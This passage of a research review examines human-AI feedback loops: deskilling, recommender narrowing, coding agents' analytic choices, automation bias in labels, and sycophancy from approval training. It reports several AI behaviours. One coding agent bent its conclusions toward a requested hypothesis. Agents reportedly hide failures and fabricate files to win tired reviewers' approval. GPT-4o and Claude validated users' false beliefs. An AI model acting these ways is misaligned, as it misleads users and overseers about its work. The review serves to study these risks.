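| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 | Performance lower by about 0.42 standard deviations |
| Fan and colleagues | 117 | No detectable difference in knowledge gained |
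| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Scores higher by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain still there a week later |

The trials differed in task and length, so averaging their results would mean little. But three of them show a similar pattern in which users did well. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts, and those who had it write text lost their gains once it was removed. In Liu and colleagues' trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. People chose how to use the AI in all three trials, so researchers would have to assign people at random to a tutor that withholds answers to find out whether it would protect learning.

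Doctors may also learn from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study looked back at the records of only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

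### Skills that people can afford to lose

Even a real loss of skill may not matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls once worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, similarly says that he no longer knows how to read a map, "and that's fine" (AAMC, *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*).

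van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to the Polish study in a letter published under the same title. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they write, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. An endoscopist who leaves the spotting of polyps to AI might take more care to bring every fold of the bowel into view. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is missing or wrong. This is a reasonable account of what could happen, but they go too far in writing that the Polish study shows it happening already. The study measured what endoscopists found and had no data on how well they exposed the bowel, so it contains no evidence of a compensating gain.

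Whether a skill is safe to lose depends largely on how people discover the machine's errors. A driver who can't read a map learns that the satnav is wrong by arriving in the wrong place, which usually does little harm. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* needed to check their position by other means because they would otherwise discover the error only when the ship ran onto a shoal. Chehade's surgeons could safely lose an old skill once they had another way to treat the complications, but until then patients depended on somebody who still had it.

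By this standard, oversight needs several of the skills in these studies. If the AI misses a polyp, only the endoscopist can find it during the examination; otherwise the patient may go home with it undetected. A pilot has to recognise a faulty altimeter and work out which instruments to trust. Programmers probably don't need to remember the exact wording of commands, as Anthropic also argues, but they do need to be able to tell when code is wrong.

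Losing such a skill also makes checking less worthwhile. The clerk who reviewed expense claims found 80% of the errors, so at a 2% error rate each check was worth £8 and cost £5. If the clerk's skill faded until a check found only 40% of errors, it would be worth £4, and the company would do better to stop checking, which would leave the clerk with no practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes this kind of decline in general terms and gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts. It also asserts that in many cases today the overseer could no longer do the job unaided, but it offers no measurements of overseers' skill.

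Some people would accept a loss of skill if overall results improved. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summarised their view as "who cares if more cancer is identified", and the opposing view as a fear that an unsupervised AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. The Polish figures don't support the first view, since endoscopists found adenomas less often with AI than they had before it was introduced. But a better AI could find more than any unaided doctor, and patients would then benefit even if doctors' own skills declined.

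*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes an essay in which two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes at diagnosis, because someone has to weigh each patient's circumstances and accept the risk. That work depends more on judgement about patients than on reading scans better than the AI. But a doctor who can no longer judge a diagnosis may choose a sensible treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have.

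## Does narrowing appear outside simulations?

Recommenders can narrow people's choices in simulations, but sceptics doubt that this explains much of what happens on real platforms. Many people had narrow tastes before recommenders existed, and their friends tend to share those tastes. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) cites research that traces people's preference for agreeable political content to their own choices rather than to algorithms. Recommenders can also show people things they would never have searched for. Simulated listeners grow fonder of whatever they hear only because a researcher built that assumption into the model.

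Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of viewers to estimate the effects of changing the company's recommender. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% but barely make viewing more diverse. Recommending the most popular titles would reduce engagement by 12%, and an older method of personalisation would reduce it by 4%. Both would make viewing much less diverse. If random recommendations barely increase diversity, most of the concentration in viewing probably comes from something other than the current recommender, such as viewers' tastes. But these viewers had already been using Netflix's recommender, and the estimates can't show how much it had shaped their tastes.

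Comparing people who follow recommendations with people who don't can't show whether recommendations narrow what people choose, because people with narrow tastes may find recommendations more useful. This problem could affect the earlier Spotify research that Holtz and colleagues describe, in which people's listening was more diverse when they chose for themselves than when an algorithm chose. An experiment avoids the problem by deciding at random who sees which recommendations.

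### Results that depend on the comparison

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and most recent of three such experiments. From February to April 2025, Netflix gave some subscribers every improvement it made to its recommender and kept others on the version from before the trial. The Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues offered people who had never played a podcast on the service either ten podcasts chosen mainly from their music history or the ten most popular with people of their age, gender and country. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) reports an experiment on a large retailer's Canadian website, where some visitors saw products that similar customers had viewed or bought and others saw no recommendations.

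| | Netflix, 2025 | Spotify, 2019 | Retailer, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8.6 million | 852,937 | 1.1 million |
| Length | 60 days | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Comparison | Improving recommender against the earlier version | Personal picks against popular podcasts | Recommendations against none |
| Individual diversity | Up slightly (1.2% more titles each) | Down 11.5% among listeners | No clear change |
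| Collective diversity | Up slightly (plays 1.2% less concentrated) | Up 6.0% | Down |

Holtz and colleagues attribute the apparent contradiction between the Spotify and retail results to differences in the algorithms, the settings and the measures of diversity, but the comparison groups probably matter at least as much. Spotify's comparison group saw the same ten popular podcasts as everyone else in their demographic group, so personal recommendations were almost bound to make listeners differ more from one another. The retailer's visitors had no shared list, and recommendations based on other customers' behaviour drew them towards the same products. Whether a recommender narrows choice therefore depends on what people would see without it.

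### How much choices changed

Aridor and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of each title's squared share of plays. Ten equally popular titles give an index of 0.1, and two give 0.5. If Netflix's titles were all equally popular, adding about 1.2% more of them would produce a 1.2% fall in the index, so this change was real but small.

The recommendations became 5.7% less concentrated, nearly five times the change in plays. Viewers can search for a famous title or continue a series whatever Netflix recommends, which probably reduced the effect on plays. The gap supports the sceptics' claim that people's own habits limit a recommender's influence, whether the recommender concentrates viewing or spreads it out.

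The plays moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly to the next 45%. The least popular half gained almost nothing. Aridor and colleagues suggest that a better recommender needs less data to find the audience for a moderately popular title but still has too little data on obscure ones, which is an example of selective feedback on a real platform.

Subscribers with the improving recommender played 0.62% more in total (counting each episode separately) and 1.2% more different titles. They also finished more titles, though the average title they played was no better a match by the available measures. All the researchers worked for Netflix, and every change in the trial had already passed its own test. The result is good evidence that refining a mature recommender needn't narrow viewing, but it can't show whether viewers' tastes would be more or less varied if Netflix had never had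 a recommender.

On Spotify, the fall in individual diversity is harder to interpret. Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy, calculated from the share s of a person's listening in each of 13 categories:

entropy = −Σ s ln(s).

Someone who listens to only one category scores 0, and someone who divides their time equally between two scores 0.69. But many podcasts belong to several categories, and Spotify divided each play among them. Someone who plays a single podcast with four categories therefore scores 1.39, more than someone who plays three podcasts with one category each, all different (1.10). Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall came from people choosing podcasts with fewer categories.

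The 11.5% figure also covers only people who played a podcast, and the personal picks increased the number who did by 36%. If non-listeners count as having zero entropy, average diversity rose by 21%. Among people who would have played a podcast with either list, Holtz and colleagues estimated that diversity fell by 11.3%. Personalisation therefore seems to have narrowed the listening of people who would have played podcasts anyway, while introducing podcasts to people who would otherwise have heard none.

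At the retailer, purchase-based recommendations concentrated sales more than view-based ones did. According to the 2017 version of Lee and Hosanagar's paper, niche products sold more with recommendations than without, but popular products gained even more, so the niche products' share of sales fell. Customers explored new kinds of product, but similar customers explored the same ones. This is the diversity paradox from the simulations, although the evidence that individual customers bought a wider variety is weak. Only 16,774 visitors bought anything, and most of them bought a single item, which leaves little individual variety to measure.

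A platform can also broaden what people see. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) reports an experiment in six countries in which Pinterest showed a more balanced range of skin tones in its suggestions. Engagement with content that Pinterest had under-represented rose by 15%, and overall activity did not change.

### Feeds and political opinions

The fear of narrowing is greatest in politics, where a feed might show people only what they already believe. Most experiments have found little effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, a 2023 paper, combines data on what all active adult US users saw with an experiment that reduced some volunteers' exposure to sources that shared their politics. Such sources were common, but the experiment produced no evidence that they polarised people.

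In another experiment, during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, along with studies of Google and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles.

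Gauthier and colleagues point out a weakness in experiments that only switch an algorithm off. If the algorithm has already led someone to follow certain accounts, those accounts will still fill the chronological feed. They therefore tested switching the algorithm on as well as off, with 4,965 US users of X over about seven weeks in summer 2023.

Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect among the 3,759 people who had been using it. Neither change detectably affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

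The proposed explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative political activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could check the accounts of only 556 people in this group, so the gap amounts to about ten people. People who started with the chronological feed also differed from those who started with the algorithmic one, because they had rejected X's default setting. They may be more responsive to an unfamiliar feed.

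The experiment shows why a feed may have influenced people even if switching it off has no detectable effect. But it found a shift in one direction, not narrowing. A feed could make someone more conservative while showing them a wider range of sources than before.

### Many people using the same AI

Generative AI can make people's work more alike even if it learns nothing from them, because many people consult the same model. Doshi and Hauser gave early experimental evidence of this in 2024. A later revision of *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) summarises their finding that help from AI could make short stories more creative but also substantially more similar to one another, so each writer could gain while readers got less variety. The models have changed greatly since then, so the size of that effect is now mainly of historical interest.

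*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) uses a data analysis task to test whether similarity extends across models. In an earlier project, 73 research teams had used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The study gave this task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It ran each agent 20 times with the same instructions and no memory of earlier runs, and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

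An analyst has to decide which countries to include, how to measure immigration, which statistical method to use and much else. Alizadeh and colleagues recorded 174 such choices for every analysis. They compared each pair of analyses using the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap that Chaney and colleagues applied to simulated users:

| Pair of analyses | Typical overlap (median) |
|---|---|
| Both by Codex | 70% |
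| One by each agent | 55% |
| Both by humans | about 45% |
| Both by Claude Code | about 45% |
| One by a human, one by Codex | 45% |
| One by a human, one by Claude Code | 38% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code exceeded it. This is true of the number of analyses, since Codex ran about as many as the humans did and Claude Code ran about three times as many. But Codex's analyses were much more similar to one another than the humans' were, and Claude Code's were only about as varied as the humans'. Analyses by the two companies' agents also overlapped more than human analyses did, so using a second model would not fully restore the variety of a group of people.

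The agents narrowed some choices more than others. Claude Code used the same 13 countries as the original published study in half of its runs, while a quarter of the human teams did. Both agents seldom included Eastern Europe. But Claude Code usually planned to repeat its analysis with one country left out at a time, a check that no human team included in its plan. Adding a few AI analyses to the human ones could therefore increase the range of methods, but replacing the humans with copies of one agent could reduce it.

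These choices made little difference to the answer. The average estimated effect of immigration was close to zero for both agents, and most analyses by agents and humans found no clear effect. Claude Code judged the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20, a similar share to the 8 of 72 human teams that did. But the agents could search the web and may have found the human project's published results, so their agreement with the human teams isn't fully independent.

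The setup also differs from ordinary research, in which people give an agent different instructions and argue with its suggestions. In the Anthropic trial described earlier, human analysts usually adopted whichever option the agent favoured. If researchers did the same here, their results would resemble the agents', but researchers with firm views might produce more variety.

### What a stated belief changed

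To see whether an agent would adopt its user's bias, Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the runs with a prompt that described the analyst as believing that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. Both agents changed their methodological choices somewhat, but their average estimates barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, increases that chance could easily explain. Among the human teams, those most opposed to immigration had a mean estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

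A direct instruction had a much greater effect on one agent. When asked for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs instead of 2. Its estimates hardly changed, but it drew conclusions from them differently. Under the original prompt, 10 of its 20 conclusions cited a rule it had set in advance, for example that at least four of six measures must show a clear negative effect. Under the new prompt, only 2 did. Codex supported the hypothesis in 5 runs, up from 3.

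Someone supervising such an agent could check its calculations, find no errors, and still accept a conclusion that misrepresented them. Twenty runs per condition on one question are too few to rule out a modest influence from the stated belief, but the jump from 2 to 18 is far too large to be chance. In this task, telling the agents what to find affected their conclusions much more than telling them what the user believed.

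### Has anyone observed the whole loop?

The similar stories and analyses do not show a feedback loop, because the AI did not learn from them. Most recommender experiments observed how recommendations changed people's behaviour, but not how the recommender then adapted to it.

Spotify did not update its recommendations during the trial. The effects shrank quickly afterwards, and some disappeared, which suggests that two weeks of narrower recommendations had no lasting effect. The retailer did retrain its recommender every three days, but it started with 60 days of data from the whole website, and 77% of the visitors in the experiment saw no recommendations, so little of what the system learned during those two weeks can have come from its own influence. The recommendations probably concentrated sales directly, not through repeated retraining. Netflix's recommender has learned from viewers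 for two decades, but an experiment that compares two versions of it can't isolate the effect of that feedback loop.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, come closest to observing a full cycle. In the spring of 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform tried to discourage late-night use with videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a week, it made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 others for eight more weeks.

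The campaign backfired. Late-night use rose by nearly 15% during the week, and was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week afterwards. The mix of recommended videos changed too, and stayed different after the campaign had ended:

| Category | Share of recommendations without the campaign | Relative change in the following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.5% |
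| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +0.6% |
| Civic news | 4.85% | −0.9% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% |

Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated. In their account, the recommender learned from users' responses and offered them more videos of related kinds. Categories that tended to appear in the feeds of celebrity fans gained the most, which supports the argument. But the researchers inferred the recommender's update from the feeds and did not observe it.

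Celebrity videos gained much less than games, which the proposed explanation does not easily account for. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so people who had started staying up later might have received more games because it offers more of them at night. Even then, a brief change to the feed would have altered people's later recommendations, but by changing their bedtimes rather than through a discovery about celebrities.

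The new mix was different but hardly narrower. By the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the published figures imply that concentration across the average feed's 38 categories rose by less than 0.1%. Individual users' feeds could still have narrowed in different directions, which an average would hide. The experiment suggests that a small push can have lasting effects on a system that learns, but it provides very little evidence about narrowing.

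The case for a feedback loop in generative AI is still largely theoretical. In Castro and colleagues' model, people decide how much effort to put into explaining what they want. Those with common tastes accept the AI's default output, those with less common tastes give it more information, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves. The AI fills in whatever people leave out with what is typical, so the results are less varied than people's tastes. Castro and colleagues describe a possible homogenisation "death spiral", in which developers train the next AI on these results and the range of output it treats as typical narrows too.

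A simplified version shows when this would happen. Suppose everyone uses the AI and gives it equally good instructions. Let people's tastes have a variance of 1, let n be the variance of the errors in their instructions, and let v be the variety that the AI expects. An AI that combines the instructions with its expectations in the statistically best way produces work with a variance of

(1 + n) × (v / (v + n))²,

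and this becomes the next AI's v. If n is 0.25, variety falls from 1 to 0.80, then 0.73, and eventually settles at about 0.65. If n is 0.5, it falls to 0.67, then 0.49, and is close to zero after eight rounds. The tipping point is at n = 1/3. Below it, retraining costs some variety but the process stabilises, and above it, variety disappears although people's tastes never changed.

People can prevent this collapse if they react to it. In the full model, users who dislike increasingly bland output explain themselves more carefully or stop using the AI, and variety can fall and recover in cycles. It also helps to make it easier for users to tell the AI what they want, which means reducing n in the simplified version. It is also extreme to assume that each AI learns what is typical only from the previous AI's output, since a developer can keep human work in the training data.

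## Do human error and machine learning reinforce each other?

When people accept a machine's mistakes, their recorded decisions include those mistakes as if someone had checked them. A developer who uses these records to train the next version trains it to repeat the mistakes. People and machine then agree more often, which looks like evidence that the machine deserves trust, so people check it less. Experiments support most of these steps separately, and one has followed the full loop from people to machine and back to people. There is much less evidence that a system in everyday use has got steadily worse in this way.

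### Doctors who believed a false label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors recruited online to decide whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. They told the doctors that an AI had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered.

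In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Useful drug (105 doctors) | Useless drug (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
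| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

When a drug works, choices like these can make a meaningless label look right. Suppose doctors treat 90% of the "sensitive" patients and 60% of the "insensitive" ones. The recovery rates are then

- "sensitive": 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%
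- "insensitive": 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%.

A hospital that compared recovery rates by label would conclude that the AI had identified the patients who do better, and an AI retrained on those figures would keep the label. The 15-point gap is the drug's benefit (50 points) multiplied by the difference in treatment rates (30 points). If the apparent confirmation led doctors to treat 95% of one group and 50% of the other, the gap would grow to 22.5 points even though the patients had not changed. This is a harmful case of performative prediction, because the "insensitive" patients lose recoveries that the drug would have given them. The hospital could find the mistake by also recording who received the drug, since treated patients recover at the same rate in both groups.

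That arithmetic can't explain the second experiment, where the drug was useless and both groups recovered at 70% however many patients the doctors treated. But a typical doctor gave the drug to about 23 "sensitive" patients and saw 16 recover, and gave it to only 11 "insensitive" patients and saw 8 recover. People tend to count the times a treatment and a recovery occur together and neglect the recoveries that happen anyway, which psychologists call an illusion of causality. Doctors who treated more patients in a group also tended to rate the drug as more effective for that group. Some doctors may have misunderstood the question and given the recovery rate, since 70% of treated patients recovered and the ratings for "sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments.

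The doctors had more excuse for believing the label than for believing in the useless drug. A typical doctor in the first experiment treated about 27 "sensitive" patients and 17 "insensitive" ones. With numbers that small, chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by at least 14 percentage points about one time in three, so a doctor couldn't rule out a modest difference in sensitivity. The researchers also didn't provide medical histories or say how well the AI had performed before. No AI learned from the doctors' decisions, so the experiments cover only the human half of the loop.

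### Answer keys that agree with the machine

Many AI systems learn from labels that people attach to texts or images. To save work, a developer may have a model suggest the labels and ask people to review them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. With the suggestions, the annotators were no faster, but they became more confident and moved their labels towards the model's.

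In one study, a model appeared much better at its task when the answer key came from people who had seen its suggestions. The model was scored using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a model's labels are correct with how many of the correct labels it finds. For some labels, its score was as much as 0.56 higher than when the answer key came from people who hadn't seen the suggestions. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found that suggestions sway experts too. Expert annotators' agreement with a model averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

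The radiologist who catches fewer of an AI's errors also comes to overestimate its accuracy. The annotators who adopt a model's answers also put them into the labels that others will use to evaluate it. Their agreement with the model doesn't prove that the labels got worse, because subjective tasks may have no single right answer, and a suggestion can draw attention to something a person had missed. Neither experiment involved training a new model on the altered labels. A developer who did so would be training it partly on the old model's answers while believing they were independent human judgements.

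### One full lap

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a small error from people to an AI and then to other people. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. A new group then judged sets of faces, saw the program's answer for each, and could change their minds.

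For comparison, the researchers also used people in place of the program. A second group of participants studied the original answers before judging new faces, and a third group then saw the second group's answers.

| Share of sets judged "more sad" | Passed on by an AI | Passed on by people |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Those who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
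| New group, before seeing any partner's answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New group, while working with the partner | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The last row includes only the answers people gave before they saw their partner's judgement of the same faces, so people had learned to see faces as sadder rather than simply copying the AI. The effect grew with practice, from 50.7% in the first block of trials with the AI to 61.4% in the last. Working with other people produced no detectable change.

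The program exaggerated the error because its training data were so inconsistent. The first group's answers were right only 63% of the time. If a program can't predict a person's answer from the faces, it is most accurate when it chooses the more common answer, and it does so far more consistently than people do. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". It then answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%. Amplification is therefore most likely in difficult, ambiguous tasks where people often disagree.

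People also deferred more to an AI than to a person, changing their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI and 11% of disagreements with a human partner. When the researchers told participants that human answers came from an AI, the rate was 32%. Both the AI's stronger bias and the label "AI" made people's own judgements more biased over time.

The loop can also improve people's judgement. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their independent estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although by the researchers' measures the two had equal influence.

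These were brief judgements with little at stake. Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once and did not train another program on the new group's answers to see whether the bias would grow again.

### Tired approvals as a training signal

AI agents might learn from user approval, a less deliberate kind of label. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a user with approval fatigue may accept a plan because its explanation reads smoothly. If developers treat that approval as evidence of success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful oversight harder, which produces more approvals of the same kind. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever the approval they measure differs from the correct, examined work they want.

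Suppose a company compares two versions of an agent. The plain version does 92% of its tasks correctly, and the fluent one 84%. An alert reviewer approves exactly the correct work, while a tired reviewer judges by how easy the work is to read:

| Share of work approved | Plain agent | Fluent agent |
|---|---|---|
| By an alert reviewer | 92% | 84% |
| By a tired reviewer | 90% | 98% |

Training on the alert reviewer's approvals favours the plain agent, and training on the tired reviewer's favours the fluent one. With a mix of reviewers, training favours the fluent agent, which makes more errors, if more than half of the approvals come from tired reviewers. If a company then replaced the plain agent with the fluent one, its tired reviewers' approval rate would rise from 90% to 98%, while the agent's error rate would double from 8% to 16%. Those reviewers would approve at least 14 of the fluent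 agent's 16 errors in every 100 tasks, and because they would reject less work, they would be reminded less often that the agent makes mistakes.

The example assumes that tired people judge by ease of reading. Mitchell and colleagues provide some support for this, citing research in which users mistook the fluency of ChatGPT's answers for a sign of accuracy. They also cite tests in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files. Training on approval would reward an agent for hiding problems where its reviewer seldom looks. But Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and their argument relies on studies of its separate parts rather than on an agent whose training went wrong in this way.

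Some developers train models on users' responses. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, trained a model that suggests code on how users reacted to its suggestions, and could collect new reactions within two hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same, so the model seems mainly to have learned when not to make a suggestion. This is a useful improvement, but acceptance rates can't show whether the accepted code was correct.

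### How approval can produce agreement

The best-studied effect of training AI on human approval is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users even when they are wrong. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and adjust the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically how this process can turn a slight bias in the raters into a strong one in the AI.

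In the simplest case, all answers that agree with the user's mistake earn one reward and all answers that correct it earn another. Let p be the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the agreeing answer, and let β measure how hard the training pushes for reward. Their result then reduces to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^β.

Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) and raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons. After training with optimisation strength β = 1, the model agrees 27% of the time. With β = 5, it agrees 65% of the time, even though the raters' preference was mild. If raters instead preferred corrections by the same margin, training with β = 5 would reduce agreement to 3%. Training on human preferences therefore makes a model more sycophantic only where raters favour agreement.

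Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of them, answers that agreed with the user earned a higher average reward than answers that corrected the mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The researchers had instructed a model to write both kinds of answer, so the percentage may differ for answers an AI would give without such instructions.

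Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person is likely to share the misconception. This would apply to anyone who approves work they asked an agent to do, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

Sycophancy also has sources other than approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 13 versions of small open models, from before any assistant training to public release. The base models, which had no assistant training, already moved towards an answer when the question came with a claim that the answer was right, and they gave more weight to a professor's claim than to a stranger's. They had presumably learned this from human writing.

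When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answer, while every later version gave up correct answers more often. In one family of models, Tülu 3, this appeared when the model was learning to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences, and preference training then reduced it. In another, OLMo 2, it increased at every stage. Approval could still be an indirect cause, because example answers often come from existing AI models, which may have learned from approval themselves. Yao and colleagues could not check this because they could not separate the ingredients of each company's training.

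### When users reward the wrong thing

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 is a clear case of user approval affecting a product. The updated GPT-4o model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward during training. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a trial with a small number of users had gone well.

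The ratings therefore misled OpenAI both in training and in the decision to release the update. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. The loop also ran only briefly, because OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy.

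Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar conflict between users' ratings and their interests in Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three dangers:

- the user might come to believe something false;
- the user might hand over a moral judgement;
- the user might let Claude take over a personal decision, such as what to write to a partner.

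Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Claude usually contributed by validating what the user already thought rather than by inventing facts. Users often sought this validation and built on it, so the danger tended to grow during the conversation, in a feedback loop that doesn't require retraining the model.

The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those with signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. When users seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that wasn't really theirs, ratings were well below average, often because the users expressed regret. Developers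 can therefore use ratings to find harm that users recognise, but ratings also reward harm that users don't notice.

People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show whether the user liked the risky part. The ratings also don't show how training on them would affect a model. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers. They generated 32 answers to each and used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to pick the best. Picking from more answers didn't substantially change the share of harmful ones, so in this test the reward model neither amplified nor corrected the problem.

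Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop would produce that pattern, but so would a change in who leaves ratings or users becoming more willing to discuss personal troubles. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

There is better evidence that agreeable answers encourage dependence. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers made people trust, prefer and depend on an AI more. The answers also made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else.

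### Which links have been observed

| Link in the loop | Evidence | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|
| People's decisions move towards the machine's | Observed in annotators and doctors | How often this happens in ordinary work |
| Training on those decisions strengthens the error | Observed by Glickman and Sharot; a likely contributor to the GPT-4o update | How often developers' other data and tests prevent it |
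| The stronger error, or a more agreeable answer, increases deference | Observed by Glickman and Sharot and by Cheng and colleagues | Whether the effect lasts for months |
| Tired approvals make an agent's work easier to approve and worse | Argued by Mitchell and colleagues | The whole link |
| Each further lap makes matters worse | None of these experiments ran a second lap | The whole link |

The last link matters most, because a feedback loop can exist without the bias growing indefinitely. In the experiment with faces, people's bias started at about 3 percentage points and averaged about 6 among those who worked with the AI, so one round doubled it. Suppose every round doubled the bias, but only a quarter of the next program's training answers came from people who had worked with the previous one, while the rest came from people with the original 3-point bias. The bias in the training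 data would settle at 4.5 points. If half or more of the answers came from people who had worked with the AI, the bias would keep growing until almost every answer was "more sad".

After the first lap, the doubling is a guess, and it would have to slow down as the bias approached its maximum. But the calculation shows why a developer needs to know which labels came from people who had already seen a machine's answer. If the two kinds of label are mixed without a record, nobody can tell how close the system is to the point where errors start to compound.

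### Where the loop can be broken

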